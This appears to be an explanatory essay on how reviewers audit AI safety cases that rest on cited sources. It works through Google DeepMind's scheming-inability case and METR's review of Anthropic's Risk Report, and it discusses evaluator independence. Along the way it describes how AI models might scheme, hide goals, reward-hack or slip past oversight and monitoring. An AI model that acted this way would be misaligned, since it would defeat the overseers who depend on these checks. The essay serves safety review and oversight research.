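# Auditing AI safety cases that rest on outside sources

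## What a safety case is and how outside work enters it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry adopted the practice in the 1960s, other dangerous industries followed, and some developers of the most capable AI models have taken it up in the last few years. The author of a safety case has to explain why the test results show that the system is safe enough, rather than just list them and leave the reader to work that out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides the document into four parts: an objective (what counts as safe enough), an argument that the system meets it, the evidence for that argument, and a scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). The reader should assume that the system is unsafe until the author has made the argument convincingly.

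Some of the evidence for a safety case is outside the document, in cited work such as published studies, other people's tests and forecasts. An outside source here means anything the case cites but does not contain, so a company's own earlier report counts as one. The reader often gets only a sentence and a reference, and has to decide how far to trust the source.

### A small example

Suppose a company wants to put a small language model, much less capable than the strongest ones, on a public website. Its staff worry that somebody with no training could use the model to carry out a damaging cyberattack. Their safety case might go like this.

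The top claim is that, over the next twelve months, offering the model on the website will not noticeably raise the risk that an untrained person carries out a damaging cyberattack.

- Sub-claim A: an untrained person cannot carry out such an attack without exploit code, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in the target's software. Evidence: a published study of past attacks.
- Sub-claim B: the model cannot write working exploit code, even for a user who is good at prompting it. Evidence: its score on a public benchmark, and a test by an outside laboratory.
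- Sub-claim C: new tools and prompting tricks will not change this within twelve months. Evidence: a forecast from the past progress of similar models.

The argument joins these sub-claims. If the attacker needs the code, and the model cannot supply it now or within the year, then the model gives the attacker no meaningful help. Each sub-claim is a premise, a statement the conclusion depends on, and here every premise rests on work that the company's staff may not have done themselves.

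Buhl and colleagues sketch a case of the same type, which they call an inability argument. Their hypothetical developer considers a risk unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. The developer also allows for a year of improvement in prompting and tools, after which it has to write a new case.

Authors often draw the argument as a diagram, and two notations are common. The first, Claims-Argument-Evidence, uses the three elements in its name. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that connects the two. For example, "the model cannot write working exploit code" is a claim, the benchmark report is evidence, and the argument connecting them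 might be "a model that fails these tasks will also fail against real targets". The second, Goal Structuring Notation, has roughly the same elements but calls a claim a goal, an argument step a strategy, and a piece of evidence a solution. It also has separate symbols for context and assumptions, such as "the website gives the model no internet access".

Authors sometimes leave out the argument that connects a claim to its evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on the evidence. This omission is especially damaging when the evidence is cited work, because the argument is where the author would have to explain transfer, that is, how far a finding made in one setting holds for the system and use in the case.

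Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt part of a case a defeater, and there are three kinds. First, a reviewer can deny the claim, for instance by finding an untrained teenager who shut down a hospital with a stolen password and no exploit code. That would rebut sub-claim A whatever the cited study contains. Second, the reviewer can deny the evidence, because the laboratory tested an older version of the model, for example, or because the study does not include the figure that the company took from it. Third, the reviewer can accept the evidence but deny that it supports the claim. If the benchmark consists of textbook flaws, for example, a low score on it is weak evidence of how the model would perform on real software. A reviewer can challenge the step from the sub-claims to the top claim in the same way. All three sub-claims could be true and the top claim still false if the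 model helps an attacker find exploit code that somebody else has already posted.

Attacks on the link are the easiest to miss when the evidence comes from outside, because every cited sentence may be accurate. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) raised doubts of all three kinds about a case that Google DeepMind had published.

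### Where the practice came from, and how AI developers use it

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as part of a move away from regulation by detailed rules. The regulator would set the goal, and the operator, who knew the plant best, would choose how to meet it and argue that the chosen means were good enough. The offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways did so after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment of the same period. High-rise housing is the most recent sector to adopt them, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

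It is unclear how well safety cases work. A review after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted the risk that they turn into paperwork, which Feakins and colleagues discuss as "paper safety". Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted the method because it looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that it was useful. Buhl and colleagues add that most practitioners consider it effective, which is some evidence, though practitioners are hardly neutral. A safety case should therefore give people little reassurance until someone has checked what is in it.

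Google DeepMind, an AI developer that publicly uses the term "safety case," has a safety framework that defines critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described a safety case as an assessable argument that the company has reduced the risks tied to those thresholds to an acceptable level. It also made general release conditional on approval by one of its own governance bodies. That September, the company extended the reviews to large internal rollouts of models that reach certain capability levels, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

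Anthropic publishes documents that serve the same purpose under another name. Under its earlier policy, once a model crossed a set threshold for doing AI research, the company had to make an "affirmative case" about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy to require regular Risk Reports on all its deployed models.

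Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports a top claim with three sub-claims, though it doesn't use those terms. The top claim is that Claude Opus 4.6 very probably has no dangerous hidden goals. The three numbered sub-claims are that models trained by Anthropic's current methods are unlikely to have such goals, that Anthropic's tests found no sign of them, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such tests. The report adds that no single sub-claim is enough.

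Feakins and colleagues complain that developers tend to write safety cases too late. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument for its safety. They say that much of the work on AI safety cases starts with a finished model and relies on testers' failure to find anything wrong with it. This probably makes outside sources more important, since an author who cannot point to design decisions has little evidence except measurements.

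### Who writes the case and who reviews it

The developer writes the safety case. In the process that Buhl and colleagues recommend, an independent party then reviews it and a board or regulator makes the decision. In practice, review and approval have so far been more internal. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive the report after it is approved.

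Outside review is compulsory only if a report both covers a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress and is so heavily redacted that a public reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusion. Since April 2026 the Trust may also ask for an outside review, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. Anthropic has at times gone beyond this minimum. The testing organisation METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February report and agreed with its conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

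A firm that builds a general-purpose model into its own product needs a safety argument for that component, but developers do not supply one, according to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They also worry that writing a good safety case, which used to be decent evidence that somebody understood the system, may no longer be, because release schedules are tight and AI tools produce text that looks coherent.

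### What a case may cite, and what its reader cannot see

Research papers are usually the easiest sources to check, because anyone can open them. But a safety case gives the reader only the author's paraphrase, which may leave out the conditions of the experiment and the hedges around the result. For example, in its Risk Report, Anthropic cites its researchers' difficulty in deliberately training misaligned models as some evidence that small deviations in ordinary training will not accidentally produce a subtly misaligned model. Most of those studies used models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.6 is more capable and more coherent. An author who cited the same work more briefly could easily omit that detail, and the reader would not know to ask about it.

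In a third-party evaluation, somebody other than the developer tests the model. Readers cannot see which version of the model the testers had, how long they had it, what tools they had, or what they had to leave out of the published account. Anthropic's policy forbids its outside reviewers to disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size, and otherwise leaves them free to publish. This is reasonable, but a public reader still cannot retrace a judgement that rests partly on private material.

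A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and readers see the result as a number. How to interpret that number depends heavily on whether the model saw the answers in training and how hard the testers tried. Anthropic reports that each public test set in its alignment assessment contains a marker string, which lets the company filter the set out of its training data, but readers have to take the filtering on trust. Readers also can't tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the testers made too little effort. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

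A safety case relies on forecasts wherever it has to hold for a period of time, as in sub-claim C. The reader sees a trend line and a date, but not the other trend lines that the forecaster could have drawn from the same data, or drew and discarded. Anthropic has found such forecasts difficult. An earlier version of its policy called for a safety margin against sixfold growth in scale, but in the same look back the company conceded that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. It had relied on observation and rough estimates.

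Expert opinion may be the most opaque kind of outside source. Buhl and colleagues want the record of an expert consultation to include the method, the experts' names and the results. Without these, "experts agree" could mean a careful survey or two like-minded essays, and the reader cannot tell who disagreed or what question the experts answered. A newer variant uses a model as the expert. Anthropic's researchers believed that their training tasks were too narrow to teach a model to seek power, but they had no precise definition of "narrow" to test this with. So they gave Claude Opus 4.5 the training code and asked it to score each task for this danger from 0 to 100. No task that it managed to score got more than 18. The report includes the prompt and the top score but not the training code, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the exercise.

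A safety case may also rely on the developer's own earlier documents. Anthropic's February report reproduces a long passage from the system card published with Claude Opus 4.6. A later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, refers readers to Anthropic's August Risk Report for the reasoning behind the company's increased uncertainty about risk. A reader who follows such references can go through several documents by one company before reaching a measurement, and may find that some material is redacted (one appendix of the February report appears in the table of contents only as "Appendix redacted"). The developer may also have revised a verdict since it was cited. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months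 while those filters were off, and downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February.

### The reviewer's problem

Nobody can recheck all of this. The August report alone is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and a new one is due every three to six months. Anthropic's policy is to ask outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's case, which is roughly four months of full-time work for one person, and that covered a single round of comments.

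If a case cites a hundred works and each takes a day to read and trace, one reviewer needs about five months before repeating any experiments. Some checks take much more effort than others. Checking whether a claim appears in the cited paper takes minutes. Tracing the claim to the original data may take a day or more, and judging whether the result transfers to a new model requires someone who knows the field. Rerunning the test may be impossible without the developer's help.

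So the reviewer has to choose which premises to check and how deeply, based on the structure of the argument as well as the quality of the sources. In the website example, the conclusion loses its support if any of the three sub-claims fails. The forecast deserves the most suspicion and the study of past attacks is the quickest to look up, so a reviewer with one afternoon might sensibly read the study and spend the remaining hours on the forecast. If the company also ran a filter that blocked every request for help with an attack, and had good evidence that the filter worked, the conclusion could hold even with a bad benchmark score. The reviewer's afternoon would then be better spent checking the filter.

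## What reviewers found when they checked developers' sources

Two groups published detailed checks of AI developers' safety arguments in the spring of 2026. A team of six spent three months on Google DeepMind's case about scheming, and METR examined one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. The team of six had the published paper, the works it cited and very little contact with Google DeepMind. METR shared a chat channel with Anthropic's staff and read unpublished documents.

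### An "expert consensus" of two sources

A model schemes if it secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind's researchers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, their argument had two parts. The first was that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness (roughly, knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use those facts). The second was that the model lacked at least one of these abilities, which the company supported with its own test results.

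The test results only matter if the first branch is true. If a model could do severe harm with just one of these abilities, or with neither, it is not very reassuring that Gemini lacks one of them. The support for the first branch came from cited literature and an analogy with human employees.

DeepMind's researchers described their evidence that a model needs situational awareness to scheme as "expert consensus" and cited two works, both of which Barrett and colleagues read. The first, a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra, describes how a model might learn to deceive the people training it by reasoning about its own training. The reviewers thought this supported the idea that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness, but the essay did not establish how much is needed or how to measure it.

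The second source was a 2024 conference paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, who argue that situational awareness helps a model to deceive. They also discuss two failures that don't require situational awareness. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that fits the trainers' wishes during training but departs from them elsewhere. DeepMind's researchers used the point about deception and left out the other failures.

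How much this omission matters depends on which version of DeepMind's claim one reads. In most of the text, the researchers wrote about severe harm "via scheming". Reward hacking isn't scheming, so for that version they left out something off-topic. But the top claim in their diagram was broader: the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". Their own source describes two ways that claim could fail. The diagram also has an unhedged "could not" where the abstract has "almost certainly incapable". A reviewer who only checked whether Ngo and colleagues discuss situational awareness would have passed the citation as correct.

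The word "consensus" is also unjustified without evidence of what the rest of the field thinks. The two works have only four authors between them, and one of the works is a post on a discussion forum.

DeepMind's researchers cited three more works on how much situational awareness a model would need to cause severe harm. Two mainly covered measurement. They showed that situational awareness is real and measurable and seems to increase with model size, but not at what point it becomes dangerous. The third was more relevant because it connected a model's knowledge of itself with its behavior, and the reviewers thought it gave partial support. However, it was an earlier paper by the safety case's lead author, so it hardly counts as a separate expert opinion. The reviewers judged that the three works show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, while the safety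 case needed the stronger claim that "basic" awareness is the right minimum for severe harm.

### Evidence that was not there

The stealth requirement depended on another premise: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If a company's ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled saboteurs, a model under the same supervision would need to be as stealthy as they are to get past it. The diagram listed the evidence for this premise as "threat modelling and examples". Threat modelling means systematically working out who or what could do harm, how, and what would stop them.

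Barrett and colleagues looked for the threat modelling and the examples and found neither. The closest thing was a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company. The reviewers called this an intuitive analogy. Such a gap is harder to catch than a wrong citation, because the reader has no paper to open and check. Somebody skimming the diagram would have seen a box marked as evidence and moved on.

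For the analogy to hold, ordinary oversight must also have prevented severe harm by insiders, companies must watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch employees, and the agents must resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind's researchers had themselves raised doubts about some of these conditions but had not resolved them. For example, commercial pressure might lead a developer to supervise its models less strictly than its staff, and a model can act faster than people can review what it does.

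The reviewers also offered counter-examples in which nobody needed stealth to cause a disaster. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

These examples are good, though not as clean as the reviewers suggest. Both were accidents, while the premise is meant to help rule out sabotage. Still, if ordinary controls let an honest mistake through, it is hard to see why they would reliably stop a deliberate change that looks like one. Knight Capital's loss is also too small to count as severe under the reviewers' own definition, which starts at $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. For the CrowdStrike outage, they put the UK cost at an estimated "$2 billion or more", citing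 a trade-press article with a headline that it "could cost" the economy "up to £2.3bn". The number may well be right, since £2.3 billion is more than $2 billion, but the reviewers changed "up to" to "or more", which is the kind of discrepancy a source review is meant to catch.

### Moderate and weak confirmation

For the second branch, that the model lacked one of the two abilities, Barrett and colleagues judged how much the test results really supported the claim. They borrowed their method from confirmation theory, where the question is how much more one would expect to see the evidence E if the claim C were true than if it were false. This can be written as a likelihood ratio:

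P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

If the ratio is close to 1, the evidence should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without dangerous stealth abilities would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with them would still fail 60% of the time because the tests miss its kind of stealth. The ratio is then about 1.6, so someone who was 50% confident that the model lacks these abilities should be about 61% confident after seeing it fail. With better tests that a stealthy model would fail only 20% of the time, the ratio would be 4.75 and the same score would raise confidence to about 83%.

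The reviewers used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They did not publish ratios because they thought the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped too much.

| Step in the argument | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Failing the tests is a good sign that the model lacks the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
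| The model lacks the ability that would matter in real use | Weak | Weak |

The support is weakest in the bottom row, the one the safety case relied on. A model might fail a test of situational awareness because it gives up too early or uses tools badly. In real use, other software, stored memory or broad permissions might supply what the model lacks on its own. The reviewers also estimated that the eleven tests of situational awareness amounted to only about three different tests, because nine were variations on one pattern.

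The two team members who did the grading said that it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but that the grades themselves were not directly useful. That seems right, because two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a grade should be "weak" or "moderate", whereas anyone can check the findings about "expert consensus" by reading two documents.

DeepMind could fairly object to the standard the reviewers applied. To counter the developer's bias, the reviewers deliberately set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they judged the case as the basis for a deployment decision. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one. The company cites the case in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but may have meant it as exploratory research, which can reasonably start from an untested analogy. But "expert consensus" is a poor description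 of two works in any kind of document. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit about its argument and some of its own doubts, which made the faults possible to find. They could notice that the "threat modelling and examples" were missing only because DeepMind's researchers had written those words in a box.

### A survey of sixteen people

METR's review concerned the risk that a model could carry out research and development by itself, which might lead to dangerous technology or very fast progress in AI. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was not close to fully automating research in key fields. The company focused on AI research, the field it knows best, as an early proxy for the others. Most of its tests of autonomous work were no longer useful because its models had reached the top of the scale. METR's *Review of “Risks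 from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that the company therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. Respondents were to assume modest improvements in tooling and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold, which sounds as if all sixteen answered no.

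According to the system card, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model, five of the sixteen at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic's staff then contacted these five, and wrote afterwards that the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The count of "none" came after this follow-up.

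METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but the person still had not said no. The summary had counted all sixteen participants as saying no, though only eleven had done so at first. METR proposed a more accurate version, which said that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

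A member of the public could have followed part of this citation chain and found the five dissenters in the system card, but only someone with access to Anthropic could have found the missing answer.

One blank does not change the level of risk much, but METR listed the miscount as a significant issue, a grade it uses for problems that create real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion. The survey had worse faults, and the worst was probably the choice of answers. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all sixteen people had thought the chance was 45%, they would have ticked the same box as people who thought there was no chance, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. That is weak evidence for the conclusion that a catastrophe is *very* unlikely. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or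 letting people write a percentage.

Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so anyone who gave a low-risk answer because they had misread the question had no similar chance to correct it. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form. It called this a minor issue because the summaries, which were all it saw, gave no reason to suspect strong pressure.

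The wording may have pushed people in the same direction. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher safety level in or out, and the crucial question sat in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had also made it doubt that people can accurately judge such effects on their own work. Finally, the survey asked about "modest" scaffolding improvements, but Anthropic left out "modest" when it reported the result. This matters because someone can easily believe that modest improvements would not be enough but bigger ones would.

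Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. METR pointed out that AI systems could speed up AI progress enormously, and create the danger Anthropic was worried about, without full automation. This could happen if they did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, while humans only chose the direction of research. Anthropic also gave no explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other sciences. METR thought the assumption was probably correct, but said it lacked the expertise in fields such as biology to check.

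### Why METR accepted the conclusion anyway

METR ultimately agreed that the risk was very low. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed. It was persuaded by its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's private answers, which included examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, but METR did not think they were enough without the outside evidence.

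METR can consistently accept Anthropic's conclusion and reject its argument, but its agreement supports Anthropic's case less than it might seem to. Much of the evidence that changed METR's mind did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Months of uneventful use can show that the release turned out all right, but Anthropic couldn't have relied on that evidence in February. The lack of reports that a company has automated its own research is also fairly weak evidence, because such a company might prefer not to announce it.

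METR's earlier estimates of how long a software task various Claude models could handle informed its view of Opus 4.6, although it had not collected the data for the review. METR was open about this and has published its method. If a later safety case cites those estimates and also cites METR's agreement as independent confirmation, the two citations will share a source, and both will lose much of their value if the estimates are wrong.

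Anyone citing the review should also choose the version carefully. METR wrote an original and an update that took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In the update, METR says it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and it mentions the miscount only in a footnote and an appendix. METR recommends the original.

### Who controls what a reviewer can publish

METR could trace the survey to the missing answer because Anthropic let it see private material. For METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, the company had given METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In return, Anthropic got some control over what METR published.

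In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had extensive control over METR's review of its report. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit the review to Anthropic before publication, mainly so that the company could remove sensitive information. METR could tell readers if anything was removed, and nothing was. But Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. This veto was limited because METR was free throughout to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people might have noticed if no review ever appeared. Reviewers who know that a company can block their work may still soften it, perhaps without realising. There is no sign of this in METR's review, which called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but readers can't see anything METR may have left out. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

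Around the same time, METR ran a pilot exercise with four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Readers could not have found this out for themselves.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had started work on this basis. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to examine the material and report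 their conclusions. It also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

The new terms are better for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, desks in its office and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic can no longer veto the findings, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports. It can still require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides which passages fall into them.

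### Whether METR is independent enough

A month earlier, the blogger SE Gyges had attacked the idea in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), mainly on social grounds. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

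Another objection concerned METR's funding. METR does not accept cash from AI companies for its services, but it does accept free use of their models for research, which Gyges valued in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traced a $10 million grant to METR through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspected that the funder had always meant the money for METR, but admitted having no proof. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If that included the $10 million grant, the grant was about a seventh of the total.

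Gyges also thought that METR was far too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and that it had no real power, since Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

This last point is hard to dispute, and METR's own past statements partly support it. In an older note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its priority was to develop the science of evaluation, which others could then use for audits. On that view, Amodei promised more than METR had ever offered when he made the comparison with bank supervisors. The argument about size is weaker. Six people can't watch a whole company, but METR found the missing survey answer with only a small team and some correspondence.

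Nobody at METR seems to have answered Gyges directly. The closest thing to a reply came nine days later from Ajeya Cotra, whose 2022 essay DeepMind had cited. She now works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could judge the evidence for themselves. Publishing would also make it easier to tell which evaluators were competent, and harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra doubted that "verifying" was the right job at present, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove.

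Publishing their evidence would answer much of Gyges's complaint about evaluators, because it matters less who an evaluator's friends are if everyone can check the work. But METR could not fully do this in the first major results under the new terms, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR told readers that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. On the same day, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same period of access.

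Anthropic can no longer stop METR from announcing an unwelcome conclusion, and readers can find out roughly how much is missing. But readers can't judge for themselves whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement. This makes Gyges's questions about friends and funding more important than if the evidence were public.

The DeepMind reviewers worked from published material, except that DeepMind clarified its top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Anyone who doubts their findings about "expert consensus" can therefore repeat the check without asking permission. But reviewers with so little access could not have discovered that one of the sixteen Anthropic employees had not answered the question.

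Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, argued at a conference in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they review, as well as access to it, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December 2026, ways for governments to help evaluators who work inside companies get money, access and independence. Government backing could stop a company from ending a reviewer's access at will, but the public would still see only what the company agreed to release unless the rules on redaction also changed.

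## Finding the premises on which the conclusion depends

A reviewer who has time to check only a few premises should choose them before opening any of the cited papers. The text of the case is enough to work out which premises the conclusion depends on, so the reviewer needs no special access to the developer.

### The removal test

The procedure has four steps.

1. List every premise, including those the author relied on without writing them down.
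2. Mark each premise that rests on an outside source, and note the source.
3. Take the premises one at a time, suppose that nothing supports this one, and see whether the rest of the case still supports the conclusion.
4. Record the smallest sets of premises whose joint failure leaves the conclusion unsupported.

Most of the difficulty is in the first step, because authors leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, discuss a teaching example by the NASA researcher Michael Holloway. A teenager named Jon wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game, and Jon's father asks for a case that Tim is a safe driver. The case has four premises: Tim has met the legal requirements, has not had an accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual.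 Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether these are the most important facts and whether they are enough. The conclusion depends on an unstated fifth premise, that the four are enough. If the father's real question is whether Jon will arrive unhurt, he also needs premises about the car and the route.

Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists write a separate theory of safe driving by young men, including the statistics, and let the safety case cite it. The case's author would still have to argue that the theory is credible and fits Tim. This keeps the argument short and leaves the theory to people who can judge it. But it moves the most important premise into an outside source, where a hurried reviewer may never look at it.

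To find missing premises, a reviewer can imagine a situation in which every stated premise is true but the conclusion is false. In the website example, the model might find exploit code already online, so the case needs a premise that the model gives no other meaningful help. The company might also test one version of the model and release another, so the case needs a premise that the two versions are the same.

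| Premise | Stated? | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained attacker needs exploit code | Yes | A published study of past attacks |
| The model cannot write exploit code | Yes | A public benchmark and an outside laboratory's test |
| New tools and tricks will not change this within a year | Yes | A forecast from similar models |
| The model gives attackers no other meaningful help | No | Nothing |
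| The company releases the version that it tested | No | Nothing |

In the template that Feakins and colleagues criticise, the missing premise is presumably that the evidence would have revealed any risk of cyberattack. Sometimes a reviewer can tell that a step falls short but can't say why. In that case, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding the claim "something missing here" to the diagram, so that the gap is visible and somebody has to deal with it.

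The third step is to suppose that a premise has no support, which is different from supposing that it is false. The model might be harmless even if the benchmark is worthless. But a safety case has to give its reader grounds for the conclusion, and the removal test shows whether any remain without that premise.

The website case loses its support if any one of its five premises fails. If the company adds a reliable filter on requests for help with an attack, the case loses its support only if the filter and at least one of those premises both fail. The smallest sets of failures that remove the support are then five pairs, each made up of the filter and one premise. Engineers who analyse faults in physical systems call these minimal cut sets. The filter is in every pair, so the reviewer should check it first.

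Before writing down a pair of premises, the reviewer should ask whether a single event could make both false. A new prompting trick might get the request past the filter and also make the model produce exploit code. In that case, an error in the forecast that no such trick will appear within the year would again be enough to undermine the conclusion.

Thirty premises make 435 pairs, but the reviewer can skip testing any pair that contains a premise on which the conclusion is already known to depend. Most of the remaining pairs matter only if their two premises come from different lines of support. Reviewers should also decide which parts are weakest before they read the developer's own opinion, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends.

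### The pilots in the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing's safety assessment had to cover the possibility that MCAS would do this when it shouldn't, and the company assumed that the pilots would immediately take the right corrective action. Without that premise, the assessment gave little reason to think that the aircraft would survive such a fault. One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing everyone on board both aircraft.

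The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both investigations, concluded in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots. The crews in both accidents had faced multiple alarms at once. The board's chairman said, in remarks reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, that they had not reacted as Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assumed they would. Boeing needed the premise that pilots would respond correctly while other alarms were going off, which is much harder to believe than that they would respond correctly to one clear fault.

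Boeing's assumption had an outside source, FAA guidance. The NTSB noted that this guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions but lacked clear instructions on how to account for multiple alerts. A reviewer who checked only whether the assumption followed the guidance could therefore have accepted it.

The available evidence should also have worried such a reviewer. NTSB officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that a flood of alarms had misled crews even in very simple aircraft, and that NASA research had shown that crews do not respond perfectly to abnormal situations. One official, Schulze, said every design needs assumptions but designers should validate them.

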